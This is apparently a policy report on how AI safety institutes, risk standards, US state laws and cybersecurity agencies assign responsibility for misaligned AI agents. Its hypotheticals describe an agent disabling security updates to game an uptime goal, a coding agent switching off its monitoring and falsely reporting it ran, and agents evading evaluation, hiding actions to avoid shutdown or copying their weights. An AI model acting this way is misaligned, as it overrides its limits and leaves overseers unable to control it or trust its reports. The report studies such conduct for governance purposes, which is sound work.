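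The AI Now Institute, an American research group, worried about the work that would remain in the renamed institute's remit. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, saw the renamed institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a turn towards military uses of AI. Khlaaf (2025) warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security could clear models for defence use before they were ready, and called for evaluation insulated from industry partnerships. The government had announced a partnership with the AI company Anthropic in the same press release as the institute's new name. That agreement was with a different unit, but Anthropic's chief executive said in the release that the company would keep working closely with the institute too.

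Kyle answered the first objection in his letter and statement. He said other parts of DSIT covered bias, through a grant programme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through work on AI assurance, which means checking and demonstrating that AI systems are trustworthy. He did not name a programme for freedom of speech or address Khlaaf's point about independence in either document.

### What became of the work on bias

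The Fairness Innovation Challenge ended in March 2025, the month after Kyle named it. It had given just over £465,000 to four projects, in higher education, finance, health care and recruitment. DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025) reports that all four found some bias in the systems they examined. In the recruitment project, researchers asked language models to rank near-identical CVs under different names. One model tended to favour women for a human resources post and men for a senior software engineer post. But the programme, though useful, was small and temporary. The institute's first grant fund under its new name was more than ten times as large, at £5 million according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

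DSIT had also just broken up the team that might have taken the subject over. Britain had founded a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in 2018 and later renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. In January 2025, three weeks before Kyle's speech, the unit announced in *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) that its public-sector work would go to the Government Digital Service, its work on assurance to a new AI Opportunities Unit, and its research on public attitudes to a third team. The unit had employed about 33 people. That October, a questioner in Parliament asked how many staff now did equivalent work. Ian Murray, a DSIT minister, gave no number in his answer, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (Murray, 2025). He replied that the department had absorbed the unit's functions into other policy teams and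 that nothing the Government Digital Service did was directly equivalent, although the January announcement had assigned the unit's public-sector work to that service.

In February 2026 Onwurah asked whether anyone was responsible for ethical standards in AI across government. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, answered that "each department is responsible for ethics and regulations" and that the Government Digital Service worked on common standards. Onwurah then asked what powers the Service had to enforce them. Narayan offered to write to the committee, because the matter was outside the minister's portfolio (Joint Committee on Human Rights, transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

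A Responsible AI Advisory Panel began meeting the following month. Its chair, Tennison, writes in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2026) that it gives early advice to government projects, including AI tutoring tools, but "is not a governance body" and cannot assure anyone that public bodies are behaving responsibly. In May, Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) reported that DSIT was "refocusing" its data and AI ethics framework into a planned National Data Library. The existing guidance stayed online, and departments still had to publish records of the algorithms they use.

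In July 2026, the UK government split up DSIT. It moved the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, and the Government Digital Service and responsibility for misinformation to an enlarged culture department. It also moved the equality office from the Cabinet Office to the housing ministry. The government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, mentions neither bias in AI nor AI assurance. The Institute for Government, a think tank, predicted that moving responsibilities around would cause more uncertainty and a loss of focus.

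The Equality Act still applies to AI as it does to any other technology, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces it. Narayan agreed that organisations deploying AI, including government departments, remain accountable for discriminatory outputs. But the government gave up a central team with specialist knowledge, and Birtwistle's worry looks well founded on that point. One written answer on bias, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, cites the finished grant programme and then the work of the AI Security Institute, although Kyle had said the institute would not focus on bias.

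### Alignment and loss of control after the change

Meyer wrongly inferred that the institute had dropped the risk of AI escaping control. In April 2025, two months after the renaming, the institute published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether an AI agent could obtain money and computing power, copy its own weights and keep itself running on new machines. The models succeeded at many of the component tasks, but the researchers judged that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. In July the institute launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on keeping AI systems to their intended goals. In February 2026, Narayan cited an alignment fund run with partner countries as evidence of British leadership. The institute says its grant funding for research into solutions exceeds £15 million.

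The budget grew as well. The institute's predecessor, a government taskforce, started with £100 million. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports a settlement of £240 million for the institute in June 2025, and HM Treasury added another £120 million in October 2026 (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). These sums may cover different periods, so they don't give a reliable rate of growth, and they don't show how much went to alignment rather than to cyberattacks or weapons. The published research and the new fund are therefore better evidence that the alignment work grew.

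On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham released a letter from the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, and told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems. Although the institute has "security" in its name, its warning was about alignment. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems.

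In September 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) still described the field as "AI safety and security". Narayan explained the new name by saying that national security had become a larger part of the institute's work, and that the name probably helped it recruit particular kinds of people.

### The American change went further

According to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*, the American institute began inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that writes technical standards, after President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The White House wanted the institute to test for dangerous capabilities and to write technical guidance for regulators on subjects including harmful algorithmic discrimination.

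In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's Commerce Secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that national security had been a pretext for censorship and regulation for too long. The new centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biological threats and chemical weapons. It would also look for hidden dangers in foreign models and resist what the administration saw as burdensome regulation of American technology abroad. His announcement didn't mention discrimination or loss of control over AI.

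Much of the technical work carried over, since the institute had already been testing models for help with cyberattacks and weapons. But its purpose changed from preparing guidance for regulators to one that included protecting American companies from some regulation. It also began to evaluate political content. When CAISI tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, it measured how often they repeated the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, as well as their security and performance. The new remit still covered agents, and in 2026 CAISI asked for public comment on how to secure them.

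The international network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 its members renamed it too, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In this case the new name mostly describes what members were already doing together, which included joint tests of models and, in July 2025, an exercise on agents. The British and American members had also already dropped "safety" from their own names.

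### Australia keeps both words

Australia has an AI Safety Institute and a separate cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, which publishes guidance on adopting AI agents. A third body, the National AI Centre, is preparing its own guidance. *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026), a web page written for the centre, refers to all three bodies.

The institute contributed *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, the report that proposed an answerable party for every agent. Gradient Institute, a research organisation, carried out the work. The report's main finding is that agents that are each safe alone can fail when they interact. Solomon describes how the risk rises as control weakens. A company that owns every agent can set the rules and monitor them. If its purchasing agent deals with a supplier's agent, the two firms need to agree on safeguards and on who will raise the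 alarm. On the open web, where an agent may meet a stranger's pricing bot or something malicious, there may be no one able to set common rules.

For that last case, Solomon's advice is to assume that the agent might be attacked and to limit what it can reach inside the organisation. A security team would give the same advice. The Australian division is therefore more between institutions than between subjects, and it does little harm as long as a company reads both documents. But a company that gives the cyber agency's guidance to its CISO and the institute's report to its responsible AI office might never connect the two.

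### New names without new powers

Of these changes, the American one altered the work most, because the institute was given a new purpose along with its new name. The British change ended the institute's role on bias but otherwise mainly affected how ministers described the institute, and its alignment research grew under the "security" name. For the international network, only the description changed.

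None of the renamed institutes gained the authority to stop an AI system. At the February 2026 hearing, a committee member asked the minister, Narayan, which British regulators could block a system before deployment. Narayan could name only the legal conditions on automated decision-making, and said most other rules apply after release. Narayan also saw no reason yet to reform the British institute's design, since it already had unrivalled access to models before their release. If its testers found an agent that switched off security updates to keep a server running, they could tell the developer, who would decide what to do.

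## What risk-management standards and AI laws say about who is responsible

When a government tester warns a developer about an agent, somebody at the developer has to read the warning and decide what to do. Risk-management standards and AI laws are obvious places to check who that should be. Standards describe good practice and are usually voluntary, while laws create duties and penalties. Most of the main standards and laws cover misaligned agent behaviour in some form, but far fewer identify anyone inside a company who must deal with it, and the duty to tell a regulator about it is narrower still.

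### Voluntary standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) treats safety and security as separate qualities of a trustworthy system. A "safe" system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions, while a "secure and resilient" one keeps out unauthorised users and withstands unexpected events. The agent that switched off its server's updates could lack both qualities, which the framework allows.

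NIST divides AI risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Under Govern, an organisation documents who is responsible for what, and its executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. Under Manage, the organisation assigns responsibility for deactivating a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use. This comes close to the decision rights a risk owner needs. But a company that followed all of this advice would still have to decide whether the responsible person should be the CISO, the head of engineering or the operations manager.

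NIST is revising its AI Risk Management Framework. In July 2025 the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. This is similar to the removal of bias from the remit of Britain's AI Security Institute, but the NIST deletions do not directly affect AI agents or who owns a risk.

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission jointly published two relevant standards in 2023. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for managing AI across an organisation, and auditors can certify a company against it. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that both mainly address narrow AI, meaning systems built for a particular task. Neither standard excludes misaligned behaviour, though. The sources of risk in ISO/IEC 23894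 include complex environments, a lack of transparency and technology that is not ready for its intended use. A company could reasonably enter the uptime agent in its risk register under any of these.

Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company first decides whether it is a provider of AI, a producer (such as a developer) or a customer. Its top management then assigns roles and authority. Like NIST's framework, the standard requires that responsibility be assigned but lets the company decide who holds it.

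The European standards body ETSI has written a narrower document, EN 304 223. The current version, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), dates from December 2025. Its scope statement, reproduced in the Estonian standards body EVS's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), treats "AI security" as a subset of cybersecurity. According to Cyber Compliance Watch's *ETSI EN 304 223*, the standard addresses threats such as poisoned training data and indirect prompt injection, and divides the work between developers, system operators and data custodians.

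The uptime agent case involves no attacker, so it falls outside the standard's main purpose, though the standard might still cover it indirectly. UKAuthority's *ETSI publishes principles for cyber security of AI* lists "enable human responsibility" among the 13 principles of the earlier technical specification, and an operator who took that principle seriously might have noticed what the agent was doing. (NIST and the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance address the security of agents in separate documents.) The three roles are useful for dividing work along a supply chain, but a "system operator" may be a company with 10,000 employees, and the role doesn't establish which of them is responsible for acting.

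### Europe's rules for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk. Such risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities, significantly affects the European market and can spread at scale. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later.

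Most of the practical detail is in the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025. Providers can use it to demonstrate compliance or choose another method. The code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, available from the Future of Life Institute, specifies four systemic risks that every signatory must identify: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Loss of control means "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The chapter lists misalignment with human intent or values as one possible cause, along with deception, resistance to changes in goals, and power-seeking. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, notes that early drafts also listed infringement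 of fundamental rights as a systemic risk. In the final version, discriminatory bias is still a possible source of risk but is no longer among the specified systemic risks.

The uptime agent is misaligned as the code uses the term, but this probably isn't a loss of control, since the company can still turn the agent off. One unpatched server is also not a systemic risk. The assessment might change if the same model began switching off updates for thousands of customers.

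The chapter also covers misbehaving models under security. It defines insider threats to include hostile operations by AI models as well as by employees, such as a model copying out its own weights. A signatory's safety team and security team could therefore each find the same behaviour in their own part of the chapter.

The code goes further than the other documents in allocating responsibility inside a company. It separates four jobs:

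- **Oversight.** A board committee, or another independent body, oversees the company's management of systemic risk.
- **Ownership.** Executives who run the activities that create the risk must manage it and the response to serious incidents. The examples are a Head of Research and a Head of Product, who can delegate parts of the work to operational managers.
- **Support and monitoring.** Another executive, such as a Chief Risk Officer, checks the work. This person must not also run research or product development.
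- **Assurance.** An internal auditor or someone similar tells the board whether the arrangements are adequate.

Signatories must also give these people adequate staff, money, computing power, and access to information and knowledge. This partly addresses the problem of an owner who lacks the skill to recognise specification gaming.

Giving ownership to a Head of Product makes sense because that person usually has the authority to stop a product. But they also have a strong reason to release it, which is presumably why the drafters wanted a separate executive to monitor the work. The measure does not explicitly give that executive the power to block a release. The job titles are only examples, and a signatory may allocate the jobs differently if its structure calls for it. Each signatory must describe its arrangements in a framework and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy, but the public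 may see only a summary, or nothing.

Reporting depends mainly on harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for an infringement of fundamental rights. The reporting period starts when the signatory learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The signatory would not have to report an agent's decision to switch off updates. It could have to report a major break-in through the missing patches within five days, because the drafters include harm that a model led to indirectly.

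### What California and New York count as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties. The law centers on catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction; carrying out a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

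Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of four events:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights without authorisation, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" that the developer has in place. This must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

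Only the fourth event can occur without anyone being harmed, so it is the main way the state might learn of misaligned behaviour before it causes damage. But the deception must be directed at the developer. An agent that hid the missing updates from the company running the server would be deceiving a customer, which would not count under the fourth definition, even though evading a user's control does count towards catastrophic risk.

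The duty to manage risk is much wider than the duty to report incidents. Large developers must publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of these risks. A large developer may therefore have to plan for behaviour that it would not have to report.

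New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has the same four definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The main difference is the deadline for reporting incidents. California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the Act, gives them 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Hochul had proposed California's 15 days, but legislative leaders got the 72-hour deadline restored. In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

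New York's reference to reasonable belief matters for deception because a company may take weeks to establish what a model was doing and why. In California, the company could argue during its investigation that it has not yet discovered an incident, but that argument would be harder to make in New York.

Neither state's law specifies which officer must own the risk. Large developers must describe "internal governance practices" for carrying out their frameworks, but they choose those practices themselves. New York also requires them to register three contacts, the first of whom is responsible for receiving the regulator's inquiries. This contact could be a lawyer with no power over any model. The same filing must list people or entities with large stakes in the company, so New York will know more about the company's ownership than about who is responsible for its risks.

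The laws could still make a company's own choice of risk owner enforceable. A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, so if the framework gives a particular executive the power to halt a model, ignoring that arrangement could be a violation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation in California, and at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York. Unfortunately, being bound by their frameworks also gives companies a reason to keep them vague.

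### The documents side by side

| Document | Words used | Misaligned behaviour covered? | Named role | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | "Safe"; "secure and resilient" | Yes, in general terms | Executive leadership; the organisation assigns other roles | Voluntary; revision in progress |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management system | Yes, if the organisation identifies it as a risk | Top management, which assigns other roles | Voluntary; certification available |
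| ISO/IEC 23894 | AI risk; risk sources | Yes, in general terms | No fixed role | Voluntary guidance |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | AI security, as part of cybersecurity | Indirectly at most | Developer, system operator, data custodian | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Systemic risk; serious incident | Yes, if it creates a systemic risk | The company providing the model | Binding |
| EU code, Safety and Security chapter | Loss of control; misalignment; deception | Yes, explicitly | Executives running research or products, with separate oversight and monitoring | Voluntary way to comply with the Act |
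| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk; critical safety incident | Partly: evading control and deceiving the developer | The developer; no named officer | Binding |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | The developer, plus three contacts | Binding from January 2027 |

### An agent that deceives its developer in a test

Suppose a large developer is testing a coding agent before release, using monitoring software that records every command. The agent finds that the monitoring slows it down, so it switches the software off, finishes the task and reports that monitoring ran throughout. An engineer discovers the lie the next morning. Nobody has been harmed, and nothing has left the test machine.

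In California, the purpose of the test could decide whether the developer has to report the deception. If the engineers were testing coding ability, the deception happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The developer would then have to judge whether the episode demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. One false statement about one log might not, but repeated false statements by a model that can also carry out serious cyberattacks might well. The developer makes this judgment first and has an obvious interest in the result.

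If the engineers had deliberately set up the test to see whether the agent would disable its monitoring, the result would not count as a critical safety incident, however alarming it was. This exception makes sense because without it, a developer that looked hard for deception would have more to report than one that never looked, and the law would discourage tests that regulators want. But it also means that developers don't have to report these results as critical safety incidents, even though a carefully designed test may provide the best evidence of how an agent behaves. Some of that evidence should still come out, because large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model. However, these summaries have no deadline tied to the discovery, and a company can redact them to protect trade secrets or security.

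New York would reach the same result under its definition, but the 72-hour deadline could apply before the developer had finished investigating.

The EU code requires no serious incident report in either version of the test, because none of the listed harms has occurred. The episode may not be a "near miss" either, which the drafters define as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. If the agent had copied its weights out of secure storage, the developer would have had to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if no one was injured. Under California's first definition, the theft of weights counts as an incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury.

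The code requires signatories to design their evaluations to reduce the risk of deception, which includes a model detecting that it is being tested and deliberately doing badly. They must also complete a full risk assessment before placing a model on the market and send a report to the AI Office. The engineer's discovery is therefore relevant to whether the company can release the model, even though it does not trigger an incident report.

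The documents also differ on how a warning is handled inside the developer. At a company that follows the code's suggested arrangement, the engineer can take the problem to the executive who owns research or product risk, and the independent monitor should hear about it as well. In California, the engineer has to rely on whatever the company's framework provides. If managers ignore the warning, SB 53 protects covered employees from retaliation for going to the Attorney General if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These provisions help employees raise a warning, but someone with the authority to stop the model still has to receive it.

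NIST's framework and the ISO standards would give the developer reasons to record and fix the deception, but would not require it to tell a regulator. ETSI's standard is the least useful here because no attacker has tampered with the monitoring.

### Where risk standards and AI practice fail to meet

A company that has named an owner for AI risk still needs a way to decide how much risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues find that AI developers have departed from established risk management in this area, among others. Their February 2026 review, from a group led by Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, sets out unsolved problems at each stage of the process, from planning to mitigation. Not all of its 29 authors necessarily endorse every part. Ziosi was also a vice-chair of one of the working groups that drafted the EU code.

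In established safety engineering, risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. US aviation rules, for example, limit failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one per billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

AI developers more often use capability thresholds. When a test shows that a model can help build a weapon, for example, the company adds safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues object that capability is only a proxy for risk. It shows that a harm is possible but leaves out much of what determines the harm's likelihood and severity.

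Suppose two companies run the uptime agent on the same model. One lets the agent change the update settings, while the other makes those settings read-only. The model has the same capability score at both companies, but only the first is likely to find its updates switched off. The agent needs no remarkable ability to do this, because the danger comes from a badly specified goal combined with too much access. Ziosi and colleagues find that many developers' frameworks focus on capabilities and tendencies, and cover access and the conditions of use less systematically.

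Developers rely on thresholds because there is little relevant history for estimating the probability of losing control over AI, whereas aviation engineers can draw on decades of accident records. A figure such as one in a billion would be mostly guesswork and could give a false impression of precision. But the risk owner then has to decide what is acceptable without the kind of limit that an aviation or nuclear regulator would provide.

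The comparisons that developers use instead can also drift. Many developers assess marginal risk, the *additional* risk over a baseline such as a competitor's latest model or their own previous one. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release may look acceptable while the total risk keeps rising, which Ziosi and colleagues call a "boiling frog" dynamic. Individual product owners might not notice the rise, because each would be looking at only one release.

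Responsibility is also hard to assign between organisations. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company such as Microsoft or Google can be both a provider and a producer, and a customer that retrains a model for its own purposes starts to look like a producer too. There is no standard method for listing who depends on whom, or who is responsible where one company's software connects to another's. According to Ziosi and colleagues, this creates blind spots at the points of integration and weakens accountability downstream. The switched-off updates are at one of these points, between the developer's model and the company's server.

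The two traditions also use "threat modelling" differently. In cybersecurity, it means working out who might attack a system and how, while in frontier AI it sometimes means working out how the system might harm the rest of the world. If an executive asked for a threat model of the uptime agent, a security team might list possible intruders, and a safety team might describe how the agent itself could cause harm. The EU code avoids this confusion by using the term "risk modelling" instead.

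For each open problem, Ziosi and colleagues name the groups best placed to work on it. They assign foreseeing misuse to developers' security teams, security experts from other industries and independent researchers, and many of the problems of setting objectives and limits to developers' safety and policy teams. They assign working out the boundaries of a risk assessment jointly to regulators, developers, supply-chain experts and standards bodies. These assignments are for research and do not settle who must answer for an incident. To keep its scope manageable, the review also leaves out communication, monitoring and reporting, which some other proposals call risk governance. These parts of risk management would do most to help an engineer who spots a problem reach an executive who can act on it.

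### Requiring an owner and saying who it is

A rule can require an owner without specifying who it is. For instance, a fire regulation might require every building to have a fire warden, or it might make the building's manager the warden. An inspector can check compliance with the first rule by looking for a name on the form. If the regulation makes the manager the warden, everyone knows whom to call even if nobody has filled in the form.

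NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 work like the first rule. Article 55, SB 53 and the RAISE Act do name someone, but only by making a company answerable to the state. That is enough for a regulator seeking a penalty, but less helpful to an employee who needs to know in the middle of the night who is allowed to shut down an agent. Even then, the RAISE Act leaves a large developer free to argue that another person, organisation or factor was responsible for the harm. The developer could, for example, blame a customer that gave an agent too much access.

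There are reasonable arguments for leaving the choice open. A Head of Research at one company may have less power than a product manager at another, and a law that required a "chief AI officer" might mostly produce people with that title and no authority. But if the choice is entirely free, a company can nominate somebody junior, or spread the duty so widely that each person assumes another is dealing with it. An auditor may then find all the required documents without learning who could stop the system.

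The EU code offers a good compromise because it assigns ownership of a risk mainly according to what a person controls. The executive who runs the activity that creates the risk must manage it, whatever their job title. By the same principle, the operations manager would own the risk from the unpatched server.

The company running the server has no duty to apply this principle, however, because the code covers providers of the most advanced models, not their business customers. If the company did apply it, it would also need someone who is not responsible for uptime to check what the agent did to achieve the uptime figures, since the operations manager likes them.

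## How cybersecurity bodies took in misaligned agent behaviour

Most rules for advanced AI do not cover a business that runs an AI agent but did not train the model. Cybersecurity agencies usually do advise such businesses, and in 2026 they began to advise them about agents that misbehave without any attacker. Security teams can now read about the uptime agent in their own professional literature, but that literature mostly describes harm in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability, which fit some kinds of misbehaviour much better than others.

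### An uncompromised model as a security risk

On 8 January 2026 CAISI, the American centre that used to be the AI Safety Institute, asked the public how to secure AI agents. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) set aside the flaws that agents share with ordinary software and concentrated on risks that come from building a machine learning model into an agent. It divided these into three classes:

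1. **Attacks on the model.** Someone poisons its training data, or hides instructions in material it reads (prompt injection).
2. **Backdoors.** Someone deliberately builds hidden behaviour into the model.
3. **Uncompromised models.** Nobody has tampered with the model, but its behaviour still threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability. The examples are models that engage in specification gaming or "otherwise pursue misaligned objectives".

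The third class departs from Lin and colleagues' definition, under which a security problem requires an adversary. CAISI's staff asked whether confidentiality, integrity or availability is under threat, whatever the cause, which we can call the three-property test. The uptime agent meets it easily, because an intruder who exploited a missing patch could read the server's data, alter it or take the server offline.

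The request's scope was also the opposite of what most people would expect from a request about security. CAISI asked for feedback on agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, but not on people misusing agents to carry out cyberattacks. An agent that accidentally left a server exposed was therefore in scope, but a criminal's use of an agent to break into that server was not.

Misalignment was still a minor theme of the request. Its opening summary mentions hijacking, backdoors and "other exploits", and none of its questions uses the words "misaligned" or "specification gaming". MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, presented the request as part of the Trump administration's effort to move NIST's AI work from existential risk towards security practice. If MeriTalk is right, labelling the work as security may have helped keep misaligned objectives on CAISI's agenda.

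### What the replies said

Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) summarised the replies for NIST in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (AI 800-5). They found wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting.

Wallsten and Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a round-up for the Technology Policy Institute in Washington, counted more than 80 substantive comments. Commenters most often asked NIST to extend its existing frameworks instead of writing a new one. They generally regarded indirect prompt injection as the greatest threat. The controls they recommended most were least privilege (giving an agent only the access its task requires), isolation, and monitoring while the agent runs.

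According to Wallsten and Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft complained that federal definitions of a security incident do not fit harm caused by an authorised agent. Someone who finds a server that such an agent left unpatched has no intruder or stolen password to report, and the account that changed the setting was allowed to change it.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) shows how easily a discussion of misbehaving agents turns back into one about attackers. The Forum, a non-profit supported by leading AI developers, put "rogue action" first among its four concerns. It defined the term broadly, as unintended, harmful or policy-violating behaviour, which would cover the uptime agent. But the only driver it discussed was prompt injection, and its five recommendations for research and guidance do not mention misaligned objectives.

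Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) is devoted to the third class because the researchers expected most commenters to concentrate on attacks and backdoors. It draws on more than 500 benchmark runs across 14 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The researchers ran each task five times under the same conditions and often got different outcomes. They also reworded instructions without changing the meaning, introduced faults such as timeouts, and compared each agent's stated confidence with its results.

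One argument is that an agent can be a threat without being misaligned. For example, an airline's customer service agent might approve a refund on three of five identical attempts and refuse it on the other two. The airline can no longer rely on the agent to enforce its refund policy, even though the agent isn't pursuing a bad goal.

Inconsistency also makes misalignment harder to catch. Suppose the uptime agent switches off updates in one run out of 20. If the runs are independent, the chance that five test runs all look normal is 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 77%. If a company approved the agent after those five tests and installed it on 100 servers, it should expect about five to be unpatched.

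The models in the Princeton study were released between early 2024 and late 2025, so its scores are probably out of date, but its argument about standards is less dated. In one of the more useful replies to a request about security, the researchers point out that NIST's existing frameworks deal with adversaries but do not fully cover unreliable behaviour, and they recommend borrowing from safety engineering. One of their suggestions is ISO/PAS 21448, a road-vehicle specification that addresses systems that are unsafe even though every component works as designed, a description that also fits the server well.

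### The uptime agent in official guidance

On 1 May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced joint guidance on AI agents with the US National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, sorts the risks into five categories and illustrates each with a scenario.

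| Category | The agencies' scenario | Is there an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An intruder takes over a minor tool and inherits a procurement agent's wide access to contracts and payments | Yes |
| Design and configuration | An intruder exploits permissions that a customer support agent checked only once, at start-up | Yes |
| Behaviour | An insider asks a patching agent to delete the firewall logs while it is at work | Yes |
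| Structural | A small flaw makes agents pass tasks around until the system strains, and one then picks a malicious or misconfigured tool | Possibly |
| Accountability | Several agents process a payment wrongly and nobody can trace which decision was at fault | No |

The agencies classify goal misalignment as a behaviour risk. Their example is an agent that disables security updates to preserve uptime, which they call specification gaming, a term alignment researchers use. They put deception in the same category, though it would have been an unusual subject for a cybersecurity manual a few years earlier. They warn that agents may behave differently under evaluation, misrepresent their actions to avoid being shut down, or conceal vulnerabilities they find.

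The text describes agents that go wrong by themselves, but its worked example for behaviour risks features a malicious insider, so a reader who remembers only the example will think of a person with bad intentions.

The agencies advise organisations to handle AI security within their existing cybersecurity frameworks because they regard AI systems as fundamentally IT systems. They therefore recommend least privilege, isolation, logging, and human approval for actions that are costly or hard to reverse. Some of their advice comes from alignment research. They advise developers to use adversarial testing and reward modelling (training a model on a learned measure of good behaviour) to detect specification gaming, and to include security constraints alongside performance goals. They advise operators to give agents explicit "do-not-do" rules.

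The agencies tell organisations to define risk ownership for agents in their policies, but do not say which job or department should own the risk. The instruction appears in advice meant mainly for vendors and operators. An appendix adds that organisations should build in only components that "the owner fully understands and accepts the risks of". Making understanding part of ownership is good, but nobody fully understands a large language model, and the agencies themselves describe agents' decision-making as opaque. A company that followed this advice literally therefore could not deploy an agent.

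A company that follows the agencies' advice to use its existing cybersecurity frameworks will probably make the CISO responsible for misaligned behaviour, although the agencies never write that the CISO should be.

### Two meanings of "rogue agent"

The same guidance lists "rogue agents" under structural risks rather than behaviour risks. The entry concerns agents that attackers have compromised, for example by stealing credentials or tampering with a supplier's software. A manager worried about the uptime agent could look up "rogue agents" and conclude that the agencies had not addressed its behaviour.

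OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common weaknesses in web software, uses the phrase more broadly. In December 2025 it published *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), a list of risks for applications built on agents. The tenth, "Rogue Agents", covers misalignment, concealment and self-directed action.

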